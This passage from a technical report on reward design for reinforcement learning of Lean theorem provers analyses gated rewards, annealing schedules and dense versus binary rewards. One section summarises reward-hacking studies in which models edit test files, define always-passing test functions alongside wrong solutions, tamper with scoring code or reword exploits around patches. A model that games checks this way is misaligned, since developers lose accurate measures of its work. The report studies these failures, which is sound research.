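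Yan and colleagues also change how the advantage is calculated when few attempts succeed. The check alone sets its sign, and auxiliary reward sets only its size. When every attempt in a group fails, the one with the highest auxiliary score gets 0, the one with the lowest gets −1, and the rest get values in between. They argue that this guarantees every update goes in the right direction.

Keeping advantages between −1 and 0 is a weaker guarantee than it looks. If the attempts are equally long, adding the same constant to every advantage leaves the average update unchanged, because a model cannot raise or lower the probability of every text at once. Shifting advantages from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore doesn't change the average direction of training. On a theorem the model never proves, training still favors whatever earns the most auxiliary reward. Stretching the scores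 to a fixed range also cancels their overall weight, as dividing by the standard deviation does (derived here).

### Training on easier theorems

Developers can also raise P by changing which theorems the model trains on. *LeanGeo* trained first on a set where the model already succeeded 37% of the time, and moved to the harder set after that rate reached 60%. Over the whole of training, the share of benchmark problems solved in one attempt rose from 2.52% to 10.92%.

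Training statements can also come from a model's own conjectures. Kim and Yun drew 10,000 training examples from a dataset of 3.26 million proofs produced by STP, a system that invents conjectures and tries to prove them. A statement with an accepted proof cannot be false, so it can't produce all-fail groups forever. But this selection favors statements that STP's model can prove, which may not resemble the problems a developer wants to solve.

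For theorems that no attempt solves, *Leanabell-Prover-V2* proposes but does not test adding hints to the prompt, such as subgoals or part of a proof, so that the model has less left to prove. Success with a hint shows only that the model can finish the proof with that help. A developer would still have to train it to find what the hint supplied.

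## Paying auxiliary reward only for accepted proofs

Auxiliary reward takes over in an all-fail group because failed attempts can earn it. A developer can prevent this by paying it only to attempts that the check accepts, so that the reward becomes

g(1 + λa)

If only accepted proofs receive auxiliary reward, a rejected attempt earns 0 however far it got, and an accepted one earns between 1 and 1 + λB. The safe routine that never finishes a proof therefore earns nothing. On a statement with no proof, every attempt earns 0, so the auxiliary reward has no influence at any weight.

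Developers use the same design outside theorem proving. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, describes a search agent with extra rewards for things like grounding its answers and keeping costs down. When the developers added these to the score for the answer, wrong answers could earn them too. Multiplying the extras by the answer's score fixed that. The collection concludes that improving the extras now "can't come at the expense of correctness", which is too strong, because a policy can still give up some right answers to earn larger extras on the rest.

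### How much success a gated reward can cost

For a policy with success rate P, let Q be the average auxiliary reward among its accepted proofs. Its expected reward is P(1 + λQ). Let P* and Q* belong to the policy with the highest success rate, and P′ and Q′ to the policy that maximises the gated reward. Since the second policy earns at least as much as the first,

P′(1 + λQ′) ≥ P*(1 + λQ*)

Q′ is at most B and Q* is at least 0, so

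P′ ≥ P* / (1 + λB) (derived here)

If a model could reach 2% success and λB = 0.1, this floor is about 1.8%. The earlier additive floor, P* − λB, is −8%, which guarantees nothing. P counts every proof the check accepts, including any bad ones.

When one policy serves many theorems, the floor applies only to the average success rate, so the loss can fall on some of them. In the earlier example, the model proves ten theorems 80% of the time and ninety theorems 2% of the time, so one attempt at each yields 9.8 proofs on average. With λB = 0.1 the floor is 8.9 proofs, so the model could lose about half of its successes on the ninety hard theorems without violating the guarantee (derived here).

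A large weight permits much bigger losses in success rate. Let λ = 1 and B = 1, and suppose the auxiliary reward favors short proofs. A model that writes careful step-by-step proofs succeeds 80% of the time and earns no bonus, for an expected reward of 0.8. If it instead calls one powerful tactic, it succeeds 50% of the time and earns the full bonus with each success, for an expected reward of 1.0. The second policy has the higher expected reward even though failed attempts earn nothing.

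A developer can choose the weight from the share of success they are willing to lose. If that share is ε, the floor requires

λB ≤ ε / (1 − ε) (derived here)

| Largest acceptable loss, as a share of P* | Largest λB | Guaranteed success if P* = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 59.4% |
| 5% | 0.053 | 57% |
| 10% | 0.111 | 54% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 48% |
| 50% | 1 | 30% |

Unlike the additive floor, this rule doesn't require the developer to know P* in advance.

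The weights in published rewards vary widely. Zhang and colleagues gave a thinking reward only to correct answers, with λB = 0.25, so its optimum keeps at least 80% of the achievable accuracy. *StructReward* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, gives 0.25 for a correct final answer and only then up to about 0.86 more for matching reference steps, if both of its process scores run from 0 to 1. That makes λB about 3.45, which guarantees only 22% of the achievable accuracy (derived here). Its format reward of 0.10 doesn't require a correct answer, so it can still rank the answers in a group where all of them fail.

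A flat penalty for failure raises the floor. If every failed attempt earns −c, the floor becomes P*(1 + c)/(1 + c + λB), so c = 1 has the same effect as halving λ (derived here). *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) uses a reward of 1 for a verified proof and −1 otherwise, with no bonus for quality. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) starts from the same two values but assigns them by agreement among sampled answers instead of a check, then adjusts the reward for majority answers up or down by at most 0.05. With adjustments this small, the optimum keeps at least 95% of the achievable rate (derived here).

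### When most of a group succeeds

The floor describes the best policy under the expected reward, but GRPO can still give an accepted proof a negative advantage. Suppose the check accepts six attempts in a group of eight, and three of those earn the full bonus at λ = 1. The rewards are 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 1.125. The three accepted proofs without a bonus get an advantage of −0.16, so the update discourages correct proofs. This happens to accepted proofs without a bonus whenever the group's mean reward exceeds 1. With λB = 0.1, the mean of a group of eight can exceed 1 only if all eight attempts succeed (derived here).

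If every attempt in a group succeeds, only the auxiliary reward ranks them, and its weight cancels, as it does when every attempt fails. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* notes this for its own reward, so the limit of 0.05 does not bound the effect there.

Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, measured the downside on ordinary mathematics problems. They trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Each task had a length reward, which was full up to a reference length and fell to zero at twice that length. In mathematics, a wrong answer earned no length reward. Their baseline algorithm standardises each reward within a group of eight answers and adds the results. If all eight answers are correct and one has a length reward 0.01 lower than the rest, that answer scores −2.47. In a group with four fully rewarded correct answers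 and four wrong ones, each wrong answer scores −1.87, a smaller penalty.

Removing all the gated rewards raised the average score on mathematics benchmarks by more than seven points on every model, including from 41.3% to about 49.2% on the smallest, Qwen3-4B-Base. Halving the weight raised scores far less, and removing the division by the standard deviation in GRPO still left scores more than six points below the run without gated rewards. A method that used the length reward only to rank correct answers had the lowest mathematics score on every model among the seven estimators compared.

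These losses are large enough to matter, but they are compatible with the floor, which at equal weights would allow accuracy to halve. Because a single model learned all four tasks, some of the change in mathematics could come from what it learned on the other three. But the ranking among correct answers looks like the main cause, since an estimator that also removed this ranking scored at least 6.6 points higher in mathematics than one that did not.

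Leng and colleagues' remedy gives all fully correct answers the same auxiliary score. On a pass-or-fail task, the auxiliary reward then only separates correct answers from wrong ones, which the verdict already does. A developer trying to teach a preference for shorter proofs would lose that preference. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* instead drops groups in which every attempt succeeds, which keeps the preference in the remaining groups, where the auxiliary reward's weight still has some effect.

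### What gating gives up

A gated reward gives failed attempts nothing, so the model still learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. Developers usually add partial credit because of these groups.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, show how much that credit can help. Their models write programs with proofs of correctness, mainly in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. A failed program earns a score between 0 and 1 for the weighted share of proof obligations it meets, and a fully verified one earns an additional 2. On held-out tasks that required both the program and its proof, the verification rate rose from 66.1% before training to 93.5%. With a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings, it reached 71.0%. A gated bonus would also not have distinguished among failed programs, so it could not have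 provided this help.

Gating therefore suits preferences among proofs a model can already find, such as a preference for shorter, faster or more readable ones. It is a poor way to guide a model towards its first proof of a hard theorem.

### Leanabell-Prover-V2's comparison

The most direct test on a Lean prover is in an appendix to *Leanabell-Prover-V2*. A failed attempt earns a fixed failure reward. An accepted one earns the success reward plus three weighted extras:

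R = R_success + λ₁ × tactic count + λ₂ × automation level + λ₃ × state change

The tactic count is the number of steps in the proof. The automation level is the average "power" of its tactics, taken from a table the developers drew up. Tactics such as `ring`, `simp` and `linarith` rank high in the table because one call can replace many manual steps. The state-change reward is the goal-count ratio described earlier.

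The developers started from Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B, an existing prover with 7 billion parameters, and tried one auxiliary reward at a time with a weight of 1.0. They tested each model on the 244 test problems of miniF2F, with 32 attempts per problem.

| Training | Problems proved | Number of problems (derived here) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 154 |
| Success or failure only | 68.4% | 167 |
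| With tactic count | 69.2% | 169 |
| With automation level | 68.0% | 166 |
| With state change | 67.2% | 164 |

The paper calls the first extra a slight gain and the other two slightly worse, with differences of +2, −1 and −3 problems from the plain reward. It reports a single score for each setting with no spread, but lists a spread of 0.5 points for another prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, at 32 attempts. Milikic and colleagues found spreads of 0.8 and 1.1 points at 32 attempts for their two provers trained on Lean's verdicts, on the full set of 488 problems. If each Leanabell score had a spread of 0.8 points, the difference between two of them would have a spread of about 1.1 points. The largest difference from the plain reward is 1.2 points, for state change, and the best and worst extras are 2.0 points apart (derived here).

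Those spreads leave out the variation between training runs, which one run per setting cannot measure. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026), which reports a system for verifying code in Lean, acknowledges the same limit. It gives neither variance across seeds nor significance estimates because resources allowed only one reinforcement learning run.

The Leanabell runs still provide evidence about large effects. Training on the plain reward gained 13 problems, and none of the extra rewards eliminated that gain. The runs provide little evidence about which extra reward is best. They provide none about training when success is rare, because the model could already prove the training theorems in an eighth to a half of its attempts.

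The tactic-count result is especially hard to interpret. The text describes a preference for fewer tactics, but the printed formula adds the tactic count, so with a weight of 1.0 a twelve-tactic proof earns 9 more than a three-tactic one. If the run instead subtracted the count at that weight, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, a three-tactic proof would earn −2 and training would have favored failing, which is hard to reconcile with a score of 69.2% (derived here). The paper doesn't report whether accepted proofs became shorter, so the score is not evidence for rewarding brevity.

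If the run did follow the printed formula, a fifty-tactic proof would earn 51 times as much as the success reward alone. The floor would then guarantee about 2% of the achievable success rate, yet the model showed no measurable loss. The floor is a worst-case bound, and training on moderately difficult theorems may stay well above it.

### Rewarding shorter proofs

*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to shorten existing Lean proofs. If the new proof is valid and shorter than the old one, the reward is the fraction by which it is shorter; otherwise it is 0. For example, a valid rewrite that cuts a 100-token proof to 40 tokens earns 0.6. (The formula printed in the paper has the sign reversed.)

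This reward includes no fixed amount for a valid proof, so maximizing it doesn't guarantee any minimum success rate. A model that always cuts a proof by 40% gets an average reward of 0.40, while one that cuts it by 90% but breaks it half the time gets 0.45 (derived here). This is acceptable for shortening, because the original proof is still available when a rewrite fails, but a prover working on an unproved theorem has no earlier proof to use.

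Gu and colleagues compared this training with repeated fine-tuning on the model's own best rewrites. With one attempt per proof, reinforcement learning shortened miniF2F proofs by 63.6% on average, against 49.0% for fine-tuning. With the best of 32 attempts, the reductions were 70.9% and 72.3%. On the longer PutnamBench proofs, reinforcement learning achieved 14.9% against 8.2% with one attempt, and 21.1% against 26.3% with 32. They attribute the fact that reinforcement learning fell behind with 32 attempts to a loss of diversity.

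Shorter proofs are often faster to check, but not always. Repeated shortening with the fine-tuned model made 114 of 194 miniF2F proofs more than 10% faster, but some became much slower because a brute-force tactic had replaced a longer argument. *Lean Refactor* (2026) compares two proofs of a competition problem about four whole numbers. The short proof bounds one variable by 525 and has Lean try every case, which runs slow tactics on hundreds of branches. The longer proof uses more than 130 lines of explicit arithmetic. In a pipeline with a time limit, a bonus for short proofs could push a model towards proofs like the first until some of them time out and lose both the bonus and the checked reward.

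Gu and colleagues avoided the slow proofs by rerunning the shortening procedure to minimise heartbeats, a count that Lean keeps as a proxy for execution time, instead of length. This made 138 of the 194 proofs more than 10% faster, though the text was slightly longer.

### Gated penalties

A developer can also penalize length or checking time only when a proof succeeds, with the reward g(1 − λc), where c measures the amount used and runs from 0 to C. The floor is then P′ ≥ P*(1 − λC), and every accepted proof earns more than a failure as long as λC is below 1. In the earlier example, a serious attempt with a 5% chance of success and a penalty of 0.1 earned −0.05 on average, less than an empty answer. If the penalty applies only to accepted proofs, the attempt earns 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 on average and the empty answer earns 0 (derived here).

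*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on length, and shows that when the reward is pass or fail, this is equivalent to a length penalty applied only to responses that pass. The two methods differ when the reward is graded. In that case, applying the penalty only above a fixed reward threshold gave lower task rewards and overly short responses, while multiplying matched ordinary GRPO on task reward. A Lean verdict is pass or fail, so a prover developer can use either method.

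A step penalty that applies only to accepted proofs no longer discourages paths that loop forever. *Less Effort, Shorter Proofs* (2026) trains an agent for Tamarin, a tool that analyses security protocols. Following AlphaProof, it gives a penalty of 1 for every proof step, and it adds further penalties for branching and slow steps. The step penalty applies whether or not the proof succeeds, partly to discourage endless loops. If it applied only to accepted proofs, the developer would have to rely on a step limit to stop them.

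Shortening can also happen outside the reward. *NanoProof* tries removing each step from a proof found by its search, keeps the removal if the proof is still valid, and starts again. In a representative training run, this shortened 59% of the proofs longer than one tactic. Pruning cannot directly lower the success rate because it begins only after a proof exists. Training on shortened proofs may also help. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on original proofs and another on simplified versions, and the model trained on simplified proofs scored about 2% better on miniF2F, though they describe the experiment as preliminary.

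## Fading auxiliary rewards out during training

A gated reward cannot guide a model towards its first proof, because failed attempts earn nothing. Annealing lets failed attempts earn partial credit early in training and then reduces its weight to zero. The reward at training step t becomes

g + λ(t)a

Once λ(t) reaches zero, the model trains on the checked reward alone, but it starts from whatever policy the earlier reward produced.

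### Linear, stepped and triggered schedules

A linear schedule starts at a weight λ₀ and falls to zero over T steps:

λ(t) = λ₀(1 − t/T)

The developer chooses T in advance, which means guessing how long the model will need help. *CompetEvo* (2024), which trained simulated agents to fight each other, faded out the rewards for basic skills by a preset generation, usually the last one or the halfway point. When the fade ends at the last generation, the agents never train on the result of the fight alone. Fading too early can also hurt performance. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025) compared schedules for a model that answers questions from retrieved documents. Linear decay did worst, with an average drop of 2.35 points in exact-match scores, and the researchers suspect that the extra signals faded too soon.

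A linear schedule also does not reduce the auxiliary reward's effect in proportion to its weight. In the earlier example, the safe routine, which never finishes a proof, earned more than a serious attempt at any weight above about 0.09. With λ₀ = 0.2 and T = 1,000, the weight stays above that threshold until about step 545. GRPO prolongs the routine's influence because the weight cancels in groups where every attempt fails. In the earlier group with two near-misses, and a stabilising constant of 0.0001, partial credit keeps more than half of its full effect on the update until the last two or three steps (derived here). On hard theorems, a gradual fade therefore acts much like a sudden switch at step T.

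A stepped schedule gives the full auxiliary reward up to a chosen training step and none afterwards. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) rewarded a small model for each test its programs passed during the first 100 training steps, then rewarded only programs that passed every test. The model improved faster and more steadily than one trained on the pass-or-fail reward from the start. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists a similar method, SRL, which first rewards steps that resemble an expert's and later rewards only correct outcomes. These schedules rely on the model succeeding often enough by the time of the switch to learn from the final reward.

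A developer can check that assumption by tying the switch to the pass rate, for example by removing partial credit when 20% of attempts succeed. But if the model drifts into the safe routine, its pass rate never reaches 20% and the partial credit never ends. The average can also reach 20% while the model still never proves some theorems, and after the switch it gets no reward to learn from on those.

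Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, use the opposite trigger and remove an auxiliary reward when progress stalls. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on legal questions, using six auxiliary rewards one at a time for things like output format and genuine statute citations. If the best score on a development set barely improved over four evaluations, they retired the current reward, restored the best checkpoint from its active period, including the optimizer's state, and turned on the next reward.

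| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Main reward only | 0.7684 |
| Main reward and all six extras throughout | 0.7671 |
| Extras retired one by one, no rollback | 0.7718 |
| Extras retired one by one, with rollback | 0.7786 |

Keeping all the auxiliary rewards on throughout training did no better than leaving them out. Retiring them during training helped a little, and rolling back to good checkpoints helped more. However, the run trained on the main reward alone had no rollback, so some of the gain may come from returning to good checkpoints and from the extra computation. Rollback could still be useful to prover developers because it undoes behavior the prover learned after an auxiliary reward stopped helping.

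### Why the right final objective can produce the wrong policy

A policy-gradient method such as GRPO learns only from attempts that the model actually writes. Suppose that habits learned under partial credit have cut the chance of a proof to 1 in 10,000. The share of groups of eight that contain a proof is then

1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁸ ≈ 0.08%

or about one group in 1,250. The table applies the same formula to training steps of 128 theorems, the size that Milikic and colleagues used.

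| Success rate when the fade ends | Groups of eight with a proof | Such groups per training step |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 33.7% | 43 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.80% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.1 |

In the last row, the model gets one useful group about every ten steps. Milikic and colleagues reported 1,050 seconds per step, so one accepted proof takes almost three hours of training (derived here).

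*What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents* (2026) describes a run in which the model could earn 1 for an answer that exactly matched the reference, plus up to 0.2 for format. The answer reward stayed at 0.0 for several hundred steps, so GRPO could learn only from the format reward. That model had never learned the task, but a prover that had lost the ability to find proofs would likewise have no successes to learn from.

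Serious attempts also recover more slowly than they decline. Suppose one parameter sets how often the model makes a serious attempt instead of using the safe routine, and serious attempts are now so rare that a group of eight seldom contains two. While partial credit is on, a lone serious attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 when it fails, which happens 95% of the time, and +2.65 when it succeeds, for an average of −2.38. After the fade, a failed serious attempt earns the same 0 as the routine, so every advantage in the group is zero. Only the 5% of serious attempts that succeed still get a nonzero advantage, and the average is +0.13.

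The push towards serious attempts is therefore about 18 times weaker than the earlier push away from them. If the share of serious attempts fell from 2% to 0.2% over 100 steps, it would take about 1,800 steps to return to 2% (derived here). A real prover may recover sooner, because the proofs it still finds on easier theorems also change the parameters it uses on hard ones.

Some habits could outlast any amount of further training. Removing a reward for a habit does not penalize the habit, and GRPO does not lower the habit's probability on a theorem that no attempt proves. Padding in accepted proofs can also persist. If partial credit taught the model to state and prove pointless lemmas, a padded proof still earns 1 after the fade, the same as a clean one (derived here), so which one the model writes depends on its earlier training. Time-varying potentials can leave such habits behind too,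 although they never change the optimum.

*Action Guidance* (Huang, 2020) avoids fading out shaped rewards by training separate agents for real-time strategy games. Auxiliary agents learn from shaped rewards, while the main agent learns only from the sparse original reward. A prover developer could similarly train a second model on partial credit and pass only its accepted proofs to the main model. This requires a second training run, and the main model could still learn to pad its own proofs from those examples (derived here).

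### Slow and fast fades in one experiment

The closest test of timing is in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, where Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO to carry out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. The model received a reward of 10 for completing a task. At each step it also predicted its next observation and received 0.1 times the change in its prediction score. Over a whole attempt, these extra rewards could total at most 0.1, or 1% of the reward for success.

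| Schedule for the prediction reward | Success rate near the end |
|---|---|
| Never used | 49.5% |
| Constant | 1.0% |
| Slow fade over the run | 0.0% |
| Fast fade, finished early | 40.1% |

Under the constant prediction reward, success first rose and then fell to zero. The agent ended up in situations it could predict perfectly and used all 50 of its steps without doing the task. The slow fade did not prevent this. Success began to decline around training step 57 of 150, when the weight on the prediction reward had fallen only from 0.1 to about 0.068, and it did not recover in the last 30 or so training steps, when almost none of that reward was left. The fast fade ended while the prediction reward was still helping, and the agent kept doing the task.

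Wang also tried to help a collapsed agent recover by removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which had amplified the prediction reward. The agent's success rate was zero in all 11 evaluations over the next 50 steps.

Wang calls the collapse irreversible, but the runs are too short to distinguish extremely slow recovery from none. Each training step used 32 attempts, so 30 steps gave 960. A model that still succeeded once in 1,000 attempts on average would have a 38% chance of no successes in 960 attempts, and one that succeeded once in 10,000 would have a 91% chance (calculated for this report).

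Wang ran each fade once, and three baseline runs scored 49.5%, 39.1% and 51.6%, so the 40.1% from the fast fade may be no worse than ordinary training. The gap between 40.1% and 0% is much too large to explain by variation between runs. The effects may differ in size for provers, because Wang's version of GRPO compared individual steps across a group and could give a single step a much larger advantage than whole-proof scoring would.

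Fading out an auxiliary reward can also be harmless. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 7-billion-parameter model for the share of tests it passed for the first 256 of 768 steps, then only for passing all of them. The model solved 40.6% of test problems with one attempt and 57.8% with 16, compared with 40.6% and 57.6% for a model trained on the pass-or-fail reward throughout, so the early partial credit neither visibly helped nor hurt. With either reward used throughout, this model solved about 77% of its training problems at least once, so there were plenty of successes for the pass-or-fail reward to reinforce after the switch.

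### Entropy and premature convergence

Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over the available choices. A model that picks between two behaviours equally often has an entropy of 1 bit, while one that picks the safe routine 99.8% of the time has about 0.02 bits (derived here). Training usually lowers entropy because it concentrates probability on whatever has earned reward. Convergence is premature when this happens before the model has tried enough alternatives to find the best one. Partial credit can cause premature convergence by rewarding the easy behaviour before the model has found a proof.

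Wang's measurements suggest that entropy is a poor warning sign of collapse. After the collapse, the agent's wording became more varied, with entropy rising again to between 0.39 and 0.52 depending on model size, but success stayed at zero. In another run, which taught the same predictions through a separate training loss instead of a reward, entropy fell to 0.04 shortly before success climbed from 28% to 59%.

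An entropy bonus has a similar weakness because it raises the probability of unlikely text in general, and very little of that text is a valid proof. The success rate on a fixed set of hard theorems is a more reliable warning sign, provided it is measured with enough attempts to detect a drop.

### What prover developers have done

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is the clearest example of a prover trained with a temporary auxiliary reward, in this case a consistency reward for including the planned lemmas. Ren and colleagues added it "in the early steps of training" because they noticed that the proofs often departed from the plans.

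The paper gives no formula, weight or number of steps, and doesn't say whether a rejected proof could earn the consistency reward. If only accepted proofs could earn it, failed attempts gained nothing from following the plan. If rejected proofs could earn it too, then when every attempt in a group failed, training would still reinforce those that stated all the planned lemmas, even if they proved none. The model could also avoid the penalty by planning fewer lemmas, since it wrote the plan itself (derived here).

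Training on theorems that the model could already sometimes prove, with attempts made in groups of 32, limits this risk. If each attempt has a one-in-eight chance of success, only about 1.4% of groups contain no proof (derived here).

Ren and colleagues say that the consistency reward improved accuracy, but they do not report a comparison run without it or measure how closely proofs followed plans after it ended. Yan and colleagues list DeepSeek-Prover-V2 among the leading provers that use only binary rewards, overlooking its early use of the consistency reward. Kim and Yun used tactic scores with fixed values, so they did not test fading.

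### Whether gaming outlasts its incentive

Researchers have studied persistent gaming mostly in programming tasks, where a model can pass tests without solving the problem. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gives a model write access to the code that scores it, and cites a 2024 reward-tampering study by Denison et al. as an earlier controlled test of this kind. Few experiments remove the incentive and then keep training, as a fade does. Most change the prompt or the task instead.

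In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models solved arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by changing the test file. During training, the prompt ended with a sentence suggesting that the test would pass perfectly, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated almost every time. When the experimenters removed the sentence during evaluation, the cheating almost disappeared, so it depended on the prompt. Fading a reward gives the prover no such cue, because it sees the same kind of theorem statement before and after the fade. Marking the prompts during the partial-credit phase and dropping the mark afterwards might help a model tell the two phases apart (derived here).

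A model can keep hacking its reward even when the prompt explicitly forbids it, according to 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues cited in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). In that paper's own experiment, a model trained on coding tasks learned to define a test function that always passed, and 49.8% of its responses paired such a function with a wrong solution. A regularization method applied during training suppressed this under all the prompts tested and kept the gains in accuracy. The method stops the habit from forming, whereas fading out an auxiliary reward has to undo a habit that already exists.

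*Investigating reward hacking* found large differences between model families. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When prompted to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%. The models learned to exploit from examples rather than from reward, and the test measured how far the habit spread to new tasks. Still, a result on one family of provers may not hold for another.

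Developers can't rely on patching individual exploits while the reward that produced them remains. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated regulatory settings and patched loopholes as they were found. Over 100 rounds in five environments, new loopholes kept accumulating, and later attempts often reworded the same exploit to comply with the patch. The exploitation continued unless a patch repaired the reward function itself. A developer who bans one kind of trivial lemma but keeps rewarding subgoals could see similar workarounds (derived here).

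### An experiment for provers

No published prover study appears to remove a shaping reward and then measure what remains. Such an experiment would start from one prover and train copies of it with the same theorems and computing budget under three schedules:

- the checked reward alone;
- the checked reward plus partial credit at a constant weight;
- the same partial credit for the first third of the run, and the checked reward alone afterwards.

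Each schedule needs several runs, because the differences between schedules may be no larger than the variation between runs. The developers would measure pass@1 and pass@32 on held-out theorems at the switch and at intervals afterwards. They would also count leftover habits, such as trivial lemmas in failed attempts and lines that can be deleted from accepted proofs without breaking them. A consistency reward like the one in DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would suit this test, because a script can count how many planned lemmas appear in each proof.

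Very low success rates take a lot of compute to measure. At a success rate of 1 in 10,000, a 95% chance of seeing even one success requires about 30,000 attempts, or roughly 3.4 hours of scoring per theorem at the speed Milikic and colleagues reported (derived here). A test that needs less compute is to collect accepted proofs before training starts and track the probability that each copy of the model assigns to them. If that probability falls during the partial-credit phase and stays below its level in copies trained on the checked reward alone, fading out the partial credit has not undone the damage.

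## Experiments that compare dense and binary rewards

A binary reward depends only on whether the finished proof is accepted. A dense reward also scores partial progress, so failed attempts can receive different rewards. Few research groups have trained the same model with each reward to compare them. In Lean, those that did found that dense rewards helped the model solve a few more benchmark problems. In program verification, one comparison found a much larger gain.

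### Tactic scores and the verdict in Lean

Kim and Yun ran the most direct comparison for Lean provers. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, the prover from the STP self-play system and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. The DeepSeek model wrote poor proofs during reinforcement learning, so they first fine-tuned it on 500,000 of STP's proofs. They trained both models on 10,000 theorems, with four attempts per theorem. Each run took about a day on four GPUs, and the models wrote Lean code without reasoning in words.

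They trained one version of each prover on the verdict alone, one on tactic scores alone and one on both. The tactic scores were the same as in their main experiment. Each tactic in an accepted proof scored 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error scored −0.05, and the rest scored −0.1. The table shows the share of theorems proved within 64 attempts on miniF2F and on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

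| Prover and training | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| STP, before reinforcement learning | 56.7% ± 0.2 | 19.1% ± 0.4 |
| STP, verdict only | 57.9% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| STP, tactic scores only | 56.8% ± 0.6 | 17.9% ± 0.8 |
| STP, both | 59.2% ± 0.5 | 19.0% ± 0.3 |
| DeepSeek, before reinforcement learning | 57.2% ± 0.2 | 17.7% ± 0 |
| DeepSeek, verdict only | 57.4% ± 0.4 | 17.6% ± 0.8 |
| DeepSeek, tactic scores only | 57.8% ± 1 | 17.6% ± 0.3 |
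| DeepSeek, both | 57.8% ± 0.4 | 18.5% ± 0.3 |

Adding tactic scores to the verdict raised the STP prover's miniF2F score by 1.3 points, or about three of the 244 test problems. On ProofNet it made no difference at 64 attempts, and no kind of training beat Kim and Yun's starting model.

They also tested every model with 32 attempts. Across two provers, two benchmarks and two attempt limits, the combination beat the verdict alone in seven of eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 1.4 points, and tied in the other. This pattern is better evidence than any single gap, but the comparisons are not independent, because the scores at 32 and 64 attempts come from the same trained models.

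Kim and Yun call the ± figures standard deviations but don't say whether they repeated the training or only the sampling of proofs. If the figures capture all the variation, the STP prover's gain of 1.3 points on miniF2F is nearly twice the standard deviation of that difference, about 0.7. The DeepSeek prover's gain of 0.4 points is smaller than its standard deviation, about 0.6 (derived here). Any variation between training runs that the figures leave out would make both gains less certain.

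In the "tactic only" runs, every tactic scored 1 when Lean accepted the whole proof, so the score included the verdict. Kim and Yun say that tactic scores without the verdict lack a global objective and lead to premature convergence, but these runs do not show what a prover would learn from locally valid steps alone.

The experiment is also a weak test of ordinary partial credit. The scores for failed proofs are all negative, and subtracting the group's success rate lowers them further, so a failed attempt never earns positive credit, however many valid tactics it contains. This gives the model little incentive to adopt the safe routine of collecting easy credit without finishing proofs. Its good behaviour is therefore little evidence about rewards that give failed attempts positive credit.

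Kim and Yun illustrate the gain with a problem from the 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad. The trained model proved intermediate facts before calling `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear inequalities, and Lean accepted the proof. The comparison model, the STP prover before reinforcement learning, called `nlinarith` too early and failed. Because that model had no reinforcement learning at all, the example can't separate the effect of tactic scores from the effect of training on Lean's verdict.

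### Where the gain comes from

Kim and Yun also changed the method one part at a time, using the STP prover.

| Training | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| Full method | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| No first-error propagation | 56.4% | 58.2% | 17.4% | 18.3% |
| Group success rate not subtracted | 56.7% | 57.4% | 17.9% | 18.3% |
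| Same score for all tactics in failed proofs | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| Credit on every token of a tactic | 56.3% | 57.8% | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Credit on the last token | 56.7% | 57.5% | 17.2% | 17.7% |
| Credit on the first token and the most uncertain ones | 56.4% | 57.1% | 17.9% | 18.5% |

Without first-error propagation, a tactic after the first error gets the milder score if Lean finds no error in that tactic itself. Removing propagation lowered all four results by 0.7 to 1.2 points, although it changes the affected tactics' scores by only 0.05. In a group with one accepted proof, the first token of a tactic in a failed attempt has a total advantage of about −0.88 under the milder score and −0.93 under the harsher one (derived here). The difference matters more when all four attempts fail, because the tactic scores are then the only signal. The drop could come from those groups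 or from variation between runs.

The fifth row is the most informative because it ignores the position of Lean's first error and gives every tactic in a failed proof −0.1. If every attempt in a group fails and none times out, all the tactics get the same score, which favors no tactic on average. Yet this version beat the verdict alone on miniF2F by 2.0 points at 32 attempts and 0.8 at 64. Most of the miniF2F gain may therefore come from giving the verdict extra weight at the first token of each tactic. On ProofNet, using the error position added 1.0 and 0.9 points (derived here).

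The choice of token also mattered. With 64 attempts on miniF2F, all three alternative placements scored slightly below the verdict alone.

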